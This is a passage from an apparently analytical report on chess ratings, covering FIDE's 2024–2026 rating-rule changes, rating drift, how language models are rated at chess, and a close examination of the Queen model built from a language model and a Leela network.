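The curve levelled off at about 22,250 players rated above 2200, when there were already nearly 21,000. It correctly predicted that growth would stop, as every January list from 2010 to 2024 had between 20,000 and 21,000 such players. They took the good fit as evidence that the earlier growth needed no inflation to explain it, whereas Sonas sees the later standstill as a symptom of deflation. The number of players can't decide between these views, because it doesn't show how well those people play.

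### FIDE's rule changes since 2022

FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) lists four changes that took effect on 1 March 2024. Everyone between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase, using the formula that Sonas had proposed:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

FIDE raised a rating of 1000 to 1400 and a rating of 1500 to 1700, while players at 2000 or above gained nothing. About 350,000 players were eligible for the increase, according to Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 so that beginners would not refill the range below that.

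The calculation of a first rating now includes two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Suppose a newcomer scores one point in five games against opponents who average 1500, a performance rating of 1260. The two draws give her 2 points from 7 games against an average of 1586, so her first rating is about 1428. No first rating may exceed 2200.

The fourth change concerned the 400-point rule, which treats any larger rating gap as exactly 400 points. The favorite's expected score is then 92%, so a grandmaster with a K of 10 gains 0.8 points for each win over a much weaker opponent. In January 2022 FIDE had limited the rule to one game per tournament, and about 24,000 players lost rating points as a result, according to *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system* (Smerdon, 2023). The 2024 rules removed the limit.

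FIDE then abolished the 400-point rule for players rated 2650 or higher from 1 October 2025, which affected about 70 grandmasters. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a 2650 grandmaster playing a 1900 opponent. The grandmaster now gains nothing for a win, loses 5 points for a draw and loses 10 for a defeat. The old rule still applies to the weaker player, who loses 1.6 points for a defeat if his K is 20. Nobody receives those points, so the change is slightly deflationary.

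Sonas's simulations suggested that the 2024 changes would remove about two-thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. Regan supported the full correction, although his data on move quality from 2010–2019 were mixed. The correction made the relationship between rating and the number of errors of a quarter of a pawn or more linear, but it made the relationship between rating and average scaled error less linear.

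Classical ratings may also come to measure a somewhat different skill. For players rated 2400 or above, a game normally counts toward classical ratings only if each player has at least 120 minutes for 60 moves. In 2026 FIDE began allowing approved major events to count games played at 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, or 75 minutes for 60 moves. In October, ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026) reported plans to make 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move a standard option that needs no special approval. If everyone makes more mistakes in faster games, move quality at 2700 could fall without any change in the ratings.

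### How far a comparison at 2700 could move

The largest drift that Regan and colleagues found at 2700 was 40 to 60 points of deflation between the early 1990s and 2006–09. At 2600 and 2500 they found 20 to 50 points of inflation since the late 1970s. The recent decline in the number of players above 2600, from 269 to 234, corresponds to a smaller shift. In October 2023 about six times as many players were rated above 2600 as above 2700, and at that ratio a loss of 8 points each would produce the decline. If the number would otherwise have grown, as Sonas believes, the loss was larger.

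An allowance of about 50 points in either direction therefore covers most of the evidence from the moves. This matters for close comparisons, because an engine at 2700 on CCRL today corresponds to a FIDE rating of about 2750 by Laskos's rule, and the drift since the human matches could put that anywhere between 2700 and 2800. The drift is too small to matter for Carlini's estimate that modern software on a 1990s desktop computer would play at least 450 points above Kasparov.

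The gaps between rating pools are mostly larger than the alleged inflation of 150 points. Regan and colleagues compared 32 players from the 2011 Canadian Open, who averaged 2495 on Canada's list and 2400 on FIDE's. The median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating is 230 points above the FIDE rating that the title usually requires. The two Lichess ratings of Ruoss and colleagues' network differ by 596 points, about four times the alleged inflation.

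## How language models are rated at chess

FIDE's rating pool has hundreds of thousands of players who play each other year after year. Language models have no such pool, so a tester has to build a small one around each model. The tester chooses the opponents, fixes their ratings, and decides how to show the board, what to do about illegal moves and how long the model may reason. Together these choices can move a rating by more than 1,000 points. In 2026 one test put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and another put it at 2201.

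No general-purpose model comes near 2700 in any of the main tests. The highest rating is 2243, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026.

### Opponents and anchors

In the first part of LLM CHESS, Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models each play 30 games as Black against an opponent that moves at random. Models that don't reason before answering won 0.7% of their games. They lost 71.9% by failing to follow the test's instructions, for example by giving three invalid answers in a row. They lost another 2.8% by checkmate and drew the rest. GPT-4o drew 27 of its 30 games. Its games averaged 195 of the permitted 200 moves (counting each side's moves separately), because it kept moving its pieces without forcing checkmate.

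OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium reasoning setting, but a perfect score gives no finite rating. The strongest models therefore also played Komodo's Dragon 1 at fixed skill levels. At its low reasoning setting, o3 played levels 1 to 5, which correspond to Chess.com ratings of about 250 to 750, and level 10, which corresponds to about 1375. Its performance rating against them was 758.

The same calculation gives a margin of error:

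standard error = 1 / √(Σ E(1 − E) × (ln 10 / 400)²)

The sum runs over all the games, and E is the expected score in each. Thirty games against an equal opponent give a standard error of 63 points, or a 95% interval of about ±124. If the model's expected score is 90%, the interval widens to about ±207. Games against much weaker or much stronger opponents therefore provide little information about a model's rating.

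In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that newer models such as GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player. He is one of the researchers behind LLM CHESS. Its public ranking, *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, now combines both sets of games. The leaderboard first rates the random mover against Dragon, then uses the random mover as another anchor.

Liu and colleagues' ChessArena test covered 13 language models and more than 800 games. No model beat Maia-1100, a bot trained to imitate human players rated around 1100, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

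The bot's name makes this result look worse than it is. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a website that keeps a running list of models, fixes Maia-1100's rating at 1628, so a model could be several hundred points stronger than the players whose games trained the bot and still lose to it. The result is also out of date. By November 2026, 13 language models on the list were rated above Maia-1100, and ten of them were also above Maia-1900, which is rated 1816.

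In Google's Kaggle Game Arena, models play only each other. It opened in August 2025 with a three-day knockout between eight models. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 4 and o3 each won 4–0 on the first day. Chessdom reports that o3 won the event. The Spectator reported that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, but called the play woeful.

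A knockout is a poor way to measure strength, so the organisers based their ranking on a separate competition in which every model played every other. Google planned over 100 games for each pair, and the first ranking used at least 40. The models received only text and had no tools. With eight models and 40 games a pair, each model would play 280 games, which would reduce the margin of error to about 40 rating points.

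Those ratings are precise only relative to one another, because the pool has no outside players. Kelly reported in early 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking of the models tested, but that doesn't show how they would do against a club player.

### The ratings in November 2026

The most recent ratings come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which uses four anchors: a random mover at 400, the two Maia bots, and the search-based engine Eubos at 2357. It also estimates FIDE ratings from a survey that compared people's Lichess and FIDE ratings.

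| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Estimated FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 2132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 2040 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 | 1987 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 1763 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 1652 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 1783 | 1410–2156 | 4 | 1516 |
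| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | – |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 | – |

If the FIDE estimate for Gemini 4 Carbon is right, the model would score about four points in 100 games against a player rated 2700 by FIDE. The estimate has a margin of error of about 200 rating points either way, but even the top of that range is far below 2700.

The ratings are also least reliable at the top of the list. Eubos has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, so the leading models have earned almost all their points against weaker anchors and one another. A player rated 2243 should score about a third of the points against Eubos under the Elo formula, so a series of games between the two would be a good check on the rating.

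### The board and the list of legal moves

In the standard version of LLM CHESS, a model sees the board and the legal moves only if it asks for them. Kolasani and colleagues tested two models, at their low reasoning settings, on several variations of this set-up, with 30 games against the random mover for each variation. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
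| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board as FEN, a one-line code for a position | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Legal moves always shown | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Legal moves never shown | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and legal moves both in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Previous moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |

Putting everything in the prompt raised o4-mini's score from 73.3% to 96.7%. Its Elo lead over the random mover grew from 175 points to 587, although the model and its opponent were the same. Removing the list of legal moves had a less consistent effect. Grok 3 Mini fell from a winning score to a losing one, while o4-mini did slightly better. With only 30 games per set-up, differences of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance, so o4-mini's slight improvement may not be real.

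A summary of results from the site chessbench.ai reports a larger effect, with a list of legal moves raising the share of Claude Opus's moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary, and a blogger published two versions of it in July 2026, a post titled *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) and a longer document titled *ChessBench* (2026). The site is unrelated to the ChessBench dataset that Ruoss and colleagues used to train their searchless network.

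The summary concludes that language models cannot keep track of the board accurately, but the 8% figure is hard to reconcile with other results. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, five versions of Claude Opus playing without extended reasoning made a legal move at the first attempt 89% to 95% of the time. That site doesn't list the legal moves, but it shows the position as FEN and as a text diagram, along with the moves so far. The 8% therefore probably reflects how chessbench.ai presents the position or checks the answers. Even with a list of legal moves to copy from, Claude Opus gave an illegal move 27% of the time, which suggests trouble with the format or the instructions as well as with the board.

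### Illegal moves and forfeits

A model that makes good moves can still get a low rating if it occasionally makes an illegal one. In LLM CHESS, an opponent that played random moves never checkmated DeepSeek R1. But R1 lost 60% of its games by failing to follow the instructions, and its total score was 32%. By the Elo formula, that score puts R1 about 134 points below the random player.

Frisoni and colleagues measured how much illegal moves lowered their models' scores. Their small chess-trained models completed roughly 78% to 87% of their games without an illegal move, and the first illegal move lost the game. When the researchers restricted the five best models to legal moves, their average score against Stockfish's lowest level rose from 64.1% to 77.1%, a gain of about 110 Elo points.

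Forfeits also limit how high a rating can go. If a model forfeits a share *f* of its games and wins all the others, its lead over its opponents can be at most

400 · log10((1 − f) / f)

Forfeits limit how far a language model can be rated above its opponents, much as draws do for chess engines. A model that forfeits 1% of its games can lead by at most 798 points, one that forfeits 10% by at most 382, and one that forfeits 30% by at most 147.

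Even very rare illegal moves can cause many forfeits, because a model has to make dozens of legal moves in a row. At its medium setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first attempt was legal 99.5% of the time on the Lichess Classical list. At that rate, the chance of making 50 legal moves in a row is 0.995^50, or 78%, so the model would forfeit more than one 50-move game in five if a single illegal move lost the game. The list instead allows one retry after an illegal move. If retries failed as rarely as first attempts, it would forfeit only about one game in 800.

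There is a case both for penalising illegal moves and for forgiving them. The summary of chessbench.ai treats illegal moves as the most important result, because no competent person moves a bishop through a pawn. On this view, a test that forgives them overrates the model. But under FIDE's laws, a player loses the game only at the second illegal move. A strict test also mixes the quality of a model's moves with how reliably it produces legal ones, which is a drawback for someone who wants to know how well the model analyses positions.

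### How long the model may reason

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists several models more than once, at different reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 from 34 games at its medium setting and 1963 from 51 games at its high setting. This 1,340-point gap is larger than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's two ratings.

More reasoning doesn't always help this much. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 141 points between medium and high. GPT-5.5 scored 103 without reasoning and between 378 and 523 at its four reasoning settings, with its best score at the lowest of the four. In LLM CHESS, models set to reason for longer sometimes ran out of time, which counted as a loss in games against Dragon. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, continues a text without reasoning first, but its rating of 1643 from 118 games is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's at any setting.

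Reasoning also makes the games expensive, which keeps the samples small. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $1.13 a game at its medium reasoning setting and $3.95 at high. Bhaskar and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 a game at high.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and at 2201

If both ratings were on the same scale, the Gemini 3.1 Pro of October 2026 would score about 99.8% against the Gemini 3.1 Pro of July. Three other ratings of the model fall between those two ratings.

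| Test | Reasoning setting | Games | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| chessbench.ai, July 2026 | not given | not given | 1149 |
| AI Chess Leaderboard (Reasoning), April 2026 | not given | not given | 1869 |
| Lichess Classical list, November 2026 | medium | 60 | 2037 |
| Lichess Classical list, November 2026 | high | 18 | 2178 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | high | 32 | 2201 |

The rating of 1869 comes from Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. It suggests that chessbench.ai is the outlier.

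Luck can't account for the gap between ratings of 1149 and 2201. The weakest of the eight engines in the test by Bhaskar and colleagues was rated 1978, so a player truly rated 1149 on that scale would expect less than a tenth of a point from all 32 games. A rating of 2201 corresponds to about ten points. But the test can't measure a weak player, because the engines are too strong. A single draw in 32 games would produce a rating of about 1470, and a score of zero gets the conventional 514, as C1-4B did.

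Forfeits and weak opponents could together explain most of the gap. Chessbench.ai calculates a "coherence" score by multiplying the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini scored 0.810, so it may have forfeited up to 19% of its games through illegal moves. *ChessBench* reports that the best model forfeits at most 8.5%, but that figure is for GPT-5.4, which has the best coherence, not the best rating. If Gemini forfeited 19% of its games, it could be rated at most 252 points above its opponents, even if it won every other game. Against opponents who averaged about 900, that would limit its rating to about 1149. Against opponents as strong as itself, the same forfeits would lower its rating by only about 67 points.

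The ratings on chessbench.ai fit this explanation. The top five models are only 134 points apart, from Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 to Gemini 3.5 Flash at 1015, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 in between. On the Lichess Classical list, the best results of the same five models range from 523 to 2178. Heavy forfeits would narrow the gaps between ratings. They would also favor reliable models over strong ones, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have the two best coherence scores on chessbench.ai, though they are far behind the Gemini models on the Lichess Classical list.

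The anchor that ties the site's scale to human ratings may also have lowered all the site's ratings. In the post, jonathan doesn't name the opponents or identify the anchor. But an anchor set too low would lower every model's rating equally, so it can't explain why the ratings are so close together.

The reasoning setting is the third possible explanation for the gap. Bhaskar and colleagues used the high setting, and the results for Gemini 3 Pro show that a lower one can reduce the rating by over 1,000 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the drop from high to medium was small, so the setting would explain the gap only if chessbench.ai ran the model below medium. The way the board was shown may also have contributed, judging by Claude Opus's 8%.

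The agreement between 2201 and 2178 is partly luck, since the two tests rate other models very differently. Bhaskar and colleagues rate GPT-5.6 Luna at 1822 and the Lichess Classical list rates it at 735, both at the high setting. This gap is slightly larger than Gemini's, even though both tests use anchors with Lichess ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol's two ratings, 2071 and 1587, are 484 points apart. Still, 2201 is a better guide than 1149 to how well Gemini 3.1 Pro can choose moves, because a weak player could not have scored about ten points against those engines. The 1149 better reflects how the model performs when nobody catches its illegal moves.

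### Ratings moved from one scale to another

A score against a particular version of Stockfish is less impressive than a rating, but harder to misinterpret. Frisoni and colleagues report their main results as average scores against each of Stockfish's six lowest levels, and also give ratings.

Papers sometimes compare a model's rating with ratings from another pool. One paper estimated a model's rating at 2630 from games against Stockfish's skill levels, so it described the model as stronger than 90% of grandmasters. That would be about right on FIDE's classical list, where about 140 players are probably rated 2630 or higher, compared with about 1,300 active grandmasters. But in Lichess blitz, 2630 is 100 points below the median grandmaster. The ratings of Stockfish's levels belong to neither pool, and they depend on how the tester limits the engine. Frisoni and colleagues let each level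 examine up to 100,000 nodes a move, and warn readers not to compare their ratings with those of online platforms or other papers.

Puzzles are another source of ratings that don't carry over to games. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave each model the same 1,000 puzzles and turned the results into an "adjusted Elo". GPT-4o solved 501 of them and got 1790, although it gave an illegal move in 127. On the Lichess Classical list, a version of GPT-4o released later that year is rated −53 from 211 games, about 450 points below the random mover. In a game the model has to reach good positions by itself, rather than start from one that someone else has set up, and it has to make a legal move every time.

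## The Queen model: what a rating of 2697 consists of

Queen is the clearest case so far of a language model rated near 2700, but one of its parts is a chess network that is stronger than Queen itself. Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton University released it in October 2026. They wanted a model that recommends strong moves and explains them in words. Existing language models that could write plausible explanations often wrote them for poor moves.

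### The three parts

The chess part is BT5, a Leela-family network with 240 million parameters in 15 layers. It represents a position as 64 lists of 1,024 numbers, one list per square. Bhaskar and colleagues froze this network, so training changed only the other parts of Queen.

The language part is SmolLM3, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters and little or no training in chess. A bridge of 470 million parameters connects it to Leela through cross-attention. At 16 points in the language model, a block of the bridge compares what the model is writing with Leela's representation of each square. The block gives every square a weight and adds the weighted mixture of these representations to the language model's internal state. The blocks draw on successive layers of Leela, so the language model can use the output of Leela's early layers as well as its final result.

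Each block's multiplier starts at zero, so SmolLM3 initially writes just as it did before. Training gradually raises the multiplier, which scales the block's contribution.

Leela accounts for about 6% of Queen's parameters. When Queen plays, Leela processes the position on the board once. The language model then writes an analysis, the best move, the continuation it expects, a few other promising moves and an evaluation in pawns. Queen doesn't build a search tree, and Leela never processes the later positions that the analysis discusses.

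### Learning to read Leela's representation

At first the language model could not interpret Leela's numbers. Bhaskar and colleagues trained it on questions about positions from Lichess games, in four stages of increasing difficulty. A program wrote and checked the answers.

| Stage | What the model has to work out | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | where the pieces are | list the pieces on the g-file | 99.97% |
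| 2 | what the pieces can do | which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| 3 | where the pieces will be after one to eight given moves | list the pieces on the fourth rank after a bishop move | 99.97% |
| 4 | what the pieces will be able to do after those moves | which pieces will attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

SmolLM3 stayed frozen during these stages too, and training changed only the bridge and a set of new vocabulary items, one for each square and each type of piece. Bhaskar and colleagues added these items because SmolLM3 splits square names inconsistently and associates words such as "bishop" with things outside chess. They also mixed in some questions from earlier stages so that the model would not forget them.

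Leela represents only the current board, so in stages 3 and 4 the language model must update the board itself, move by move. It does this almost perfectly when the question supplies the moves, but in a game it must also choose which moves to consider.

### Seven rounds of analysis and retraining

The model could now answer questions but had not been trained on any full explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its low reasoning setting, wrote example analyses of 15,000 positions for $652.35. Bhaskar and colleagues discarded those that recommended an illegal move or a mistake, leaving 8,602. After training on them, the model had a rating of 1782.

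They then improved it by a method that resembles how a search engine evaluates a position. If every value is from the point of view of the player to move, the value of a position is

V(position) = max over moves of −V(position after the move)

Suppose three moves lead to positions worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent. The first is best, and makes the current position worth +2.25. Bhaskar and colleagues applied the same rule to written explanations. Each round started from about 400,000 positions, taken from human games, Lichess puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish, and went through these steps:

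1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three poor, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model analyses each of the three resulting positions separately.
3. If one of these analyses recommends an illegal move or a mistake, or its evaluation is far from Stockfish's, the procedure restarts from that position. It gives up after five attempts. The aim is to find a position that the model can't yet handle, although it can handle the positions one move later.
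4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into an explanation of the original position. It has to pick the move that the formula picks, and it may not add any chess ideas of its own.
5. A program compares the new main line with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. It drops the new explanation if Stockfish considers its move worse.

The surviving explanations, usually about 250,000 a round, became the training data for the next version. Each round can carry a conclusion back by one move, so a consequence that the model first detects several moves into a line can eventually affect its choice in the line's starting position without any search.

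The ratings after the seven rounds were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Stockfish was used in nearly every step. It filtered the first examples, supplied moves when the model's were all poor, identified the mistakes and evaluated the final lines. Its evaluation also replaced the model's own evaluation of each position.

The analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol mattered less. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a second version without them, using explanations that a program assembled from a shallow search and stock phrases for features such as king safety and pawn structure. This version started at 2115, reached 2432, 2476 and 2497 in the next three rounds, and was rated higher than Queen at every stage.

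### The 32 games behind the rating

Queen played four games against each of eight engines and none against a person. Against each engine, two games began from a standard king's-pawn opening and two from a Queen's Gambit, with Queen playing each opening once as White and once as Black. The last column of the table gives the score the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 2697.

| Opponent | Nodes per move | Anchored rating | Predicted score from 4 games |
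|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 10 | 1978 | 3.94 |
| Maia-2200 | 1 | 2037 | 3.91 |
| Stockfish | 100 | 2085 | 3.89 |
| TinyGyal-8 | 10,000 | 2422 | 3.32 |
| Stockfish | 1,000 | 2597 | 2.56 |
| Leela network 11258-16x2-se-4 | 10,000 | 2689 | 2.05 |
| Stockfish | 3,000 | 2838 | 1.23 |
| Leela network 11258-24x3-se | 10,000 | 2865 | 1.10 |

The predictions add up to 22.0, so Queen must have scored about 22 points out of 32. Winning one of the games it lost would have raised its rating by about 40 points, above the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess.

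Bhaskar and colleagues gave no margin of error, but the standard-error formula in the previous section supplies one. Over the 32 games the terms E(1 − E) add up to 4.40, so if Queen drew none of them the standard error is

1 / (√4.40 × ln 10 / 400) ≈ 83 rating points

The rating's 95% interval is roughly 2535 to 2860. On Lichess, that range runs from slightly below the median international master to well above the median grandmaster. The 12 games against the three weakest opponents provide only 6% of the information about the rating, because Queen was almost certain to win them.

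Draws make the estimate more precise. If a share *d* of games is drawn, the variance of a game's result falls from E(1 − E) to E(1 − E) − d/4. If Queen drew a third of its 20 games against the other five opponents, the standard error would be about 65 points and the interval about ±130.

Errors in the opponents' ratings widen the interval further, and more games would not remove them. The anchors were Leela networks of known strength on Lichess. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), a press account, objects that this calibrates Queen's rating with the same family of engines that Queen contains. This doesn't make the rating circular, since Queen still has to win the games. However, a wrong anchor would shift every rating in the test equally, which would preserve Queen's 496-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro but might move its rating away from that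 of the median grandmaster.

Another test shows how much a rating depends on its anchor. Monroe and colleagues rated a searchless Leela network with 191 million parameters at 2374 ± 37, after 200 games against each of six other players. Bhaskar and colleagues list BT5, a slightly larger network from the same family, at 2987. Monroe and colleagues had anchored their scale to the 2299 that Ruoss and colleagues' network earned against bots on Lichess. If they had used the 2895 that Ruoss and colleagues' network earned against people, their own network would have been rated 2970, 17 points below BT5. Queen's scale therefore seems to match Lichess ratings earned against people. On the bot scale, Queen would be rated about 2100.

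There is little direct evidence from games against people, even for the Leela networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the related network BT4, playing without search, won all five of its games against a person rated above 2100. If draws are ignored, a player only 34 points stronger than an opponent would win five games in a row one time in twenty, so this result indicates that BT4 is stronger than that person but doesn't show that its rating is near 2987.

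### The climb and the dip

The same calculation gives the score behind each rating that Queen had during training.

| Version | Rating | Implied score out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| after the GPT-5.6 Sol examples | 1782 | 2.5 |
| round 1 | 2024 | 6.5 |
| round 2 | 2187 | 10 |
| round 3 | 2346 | 13.5 |
| round 4 | 2539 | 18 |
| round 5 | 2434 | 15.5 |
| round 6 | 2559 | 18.5 |
| round 7 (Queen) | 2697 | 22 |

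The fall of 105 rating points in round 5 corresponds to 2.5 game points. Each of the two ratings has a standard error of about 85, so their difference has a standard error of about 120. The fall could easily be chance, so we can't tell from the games whether the model became weaker, stayed the same or improved in round 5.

The individual gains are almost as uncertain. The largest, 242 points in round 1, is about one and a half standard errors. But the total gain of 915 points is about six standard errors, so the seven rounds clearly made the model much stronger.

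### What happened without Leela

To find out how much Leela contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version that received a text list of where each piece stood instead of Leela's representation. The list contains the same information about the position. This version went through the same curriculum and learned from the same GPT-5.6 Sol examples, but it lost all 32 of its games and has a listed rating of 514.

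Novaknown's claim that removing Leela lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points is wrong, because it subtracts ratings from different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the versions with and without Leela before the seven rounds, which were too expensive to repeat for every variant. The version with Leela was rated 1782 at that point, and the subtraction includes the 915 points it gained afterwards. Nobody has measured what the version without Leela would have reached after seven rounds, or taken Leela out of the finished Queen.

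Subtracting 514 from 1782 would be no better, because 514 is only the conventional value for a score of zero, which sets an upper limit on a rating but no lower one. If draws are ignored, a player rated about 1800 would have a one-in-twenty chance of losing all 32 games against these opponents. The games alone therefore don't clearly show a difference in strength between the version without Leela and the version with it, which scored only 2.5 points.

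The puzzles do separate them. Each version chose a first move in 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess:

| Model | Listed rating | First move not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Leela and curriculum | 1782 | 73.9% |
| C1-4B | 514 | 43.2% |
| curriculum without Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela without curriculum | 514 | 1.3% |

C1-4B, the chess-trained language model, also lost all its games. According to UofTCSSLab's *C1-4B*, it solves 48.3% of the 900 puzzles in its makers' own test. It is much better at finding moves than the two reduced versions of Queen, yet all three are rated 514, so that rating means little.

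The last row of the table shows that Queen's strength doesn't come from Leela alone, because the language model couldn't use Leela's knowledge until it had learned to interpret it. The version in that row had the full Leela network and a bridge to it but skipped the question-answering stages, and it did worse than the version without Leela. In a position with 35 legal moves and one good one, choosing a legal move at random would succeed about 3% of the time, so this version's score of 1.3% suggests that many of its moves were illegal.

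### Whose analysis it is

Leela alone is rated 2987, 290 points above Queen. By the Elo formula, Queen would score about 16 points in 100 games against Leela, its own chess component. Training taught the language model to recover much, but not all, of Leela's strength.

Leela's strength in turn comes from search. Monroe and colleagues trained their network to reproduce the choices of an earlier Leela network that examined 600 nodes per move. An earlier Leela version also learned from search results, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Stockfish corrected Queen's explanations throughout training, so Queen builds on the results of two engines that search.

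Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether Queen had merely learned to copy Leela's choice and add an explanation afterwards. They selected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as the best one. Queen chose Leela's move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. They took the 53.8% disagreement as a sign that Queen uses Leela's representation to make its own choices.

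The evidence for this is weak, because an imperfect copy of Leela would disagree with it most often when Leela gives two moves nearly equal probabilities. A small error in reading Leela's representation is then enough to switch the choice. The test also leaves out positions with only one good move, where a wrong choice does the most damage. Better evidence would come from positions in which Leela's first choice is a mistake and Queen's is not.

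Queen's predicted continuations are better evidence of what the language model contributes, because Leela processes only the starting position. Bhaskar and colleagues compared how often the first move avoided a mistake with how often the whole predicted line did. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of lines with a mistake-free first move that contain no later mistakes.

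| Model | First move sound | Whole line sound | Line holds if first move is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tactical puzzles* | | | |
| Queen | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 67% |
| *Ordinary positions* | | | |
| Queen | 97.1% | 66.6% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 63.0% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
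| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.6% | 47.1% | 64% |

Queen is clearly better at the first move, but its lead over Gemini shrinks from nine percentage points there to two over the whole line, and with 1,000 puzzles a two-point difference could be chance. Once the first move is right, Gemini and Sol continue correctly slightly more often than Queen does. This may be partly because longer lines leave more room for mistakes, and partly because the extra puzzles that only Queen gets right are difficult. But it is also what we would expect if Leela supplies the first move and the language model has to work out the rest. Queen's large lead in rating depends on the first move, because that is the only move of the line that it plays.

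*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) connects a Leela network to a language model called LLAMIA, which can also consult Leela about later positions. While reasoning, LLAMIA can try out a move and request Leela's representation of the new position. A version trained to receive Leela's assessments only as text learned to follow the engine whatever the task was, while LLAMIA learned to explore alternative moves several steps ahead. The paper's six tasks cover predicting human moves, judging puzzles and writing commentary, so they provide no rating to compare with Queen's.

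Harini and colleagues use "verbalization debt" to mean the performance lost when an engine's knowledge is passed on as text. Bhaskar and colleagues borrow the term for the 290-point gap between Queen and Leela, which is a different quantity. Queen receives Leela's internal representation directly, as LLAMIA does, and loses performance later, when the language model turns that representation into a written analysis and a move.

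### How good the explanations are

Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5 for structural and conceptual coherence. Structural coherence concerns the moves and variations discussed, and conceptual coherence concerns whether ideas such as forks and outposts apply to the position.

| Model | Conceptual coherence | Structural coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.61 | 3.51 | 4.99 |
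| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.30 | 3.55 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94 | 2.82 | 4.96 |
| Queen | 2.76 | 3.51 | 4.45 |
| C1-4B | 2.16 | 2.48 | 4.94 |

Queen matches Sol on structure, which is why the abstract says its explanations approach Sol's in coherence. On concepts, Queen scores below even Luna, which it would beat in almost every game. Queen's average concept score is between 2 and 3. Under the grading instructions, a 3 means that an explanation is generally right but contains serious false claims about patterns in the position, and a 2 means that such claims dominate.

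Novaknown points out that Sol graded its own answers as well as its competitors', and that no human player took part. Sol did give itself the highest marks for concepts and fluency. Bias towards its own answers could explain its lead over Gemini, but not why Gemini scored higher than Queen. The structural grades had some outside support, because Sol received Stockfish's three best lines and an automatic check of the recommended line. The conceptual grades depended mostly on Sol's own understanding of chess.

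In one of the sample explanations that Bhaskar and colleagues published, Queen recommends a queen move to c2 and calculates a reasonable continuation. But it also describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, when Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

The training procedure had no way to remove such errors. Stockfish checked only moves and evaluations, so an explanation with a sound line passed even if it wrongly called something a fork. Qwen, which merged the analyses, had instructions not to correct them. The merged text then became training data for the next round, so false descriptions could accumulate while the moves improved.

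## Whether the moves come from calculation or from familiar patterns

A chess player can find a good move by calculation, working out the consequences of each candidate move, or by recognition, noticing that the position resembles others in which a certain kind of move worked. Only calculation is analysis in the narrow sense, but both can lead to the same rating. The difference should show in positions unlike any the player has seen, where there is little to recognize but the consequences of a move can still be worked out.

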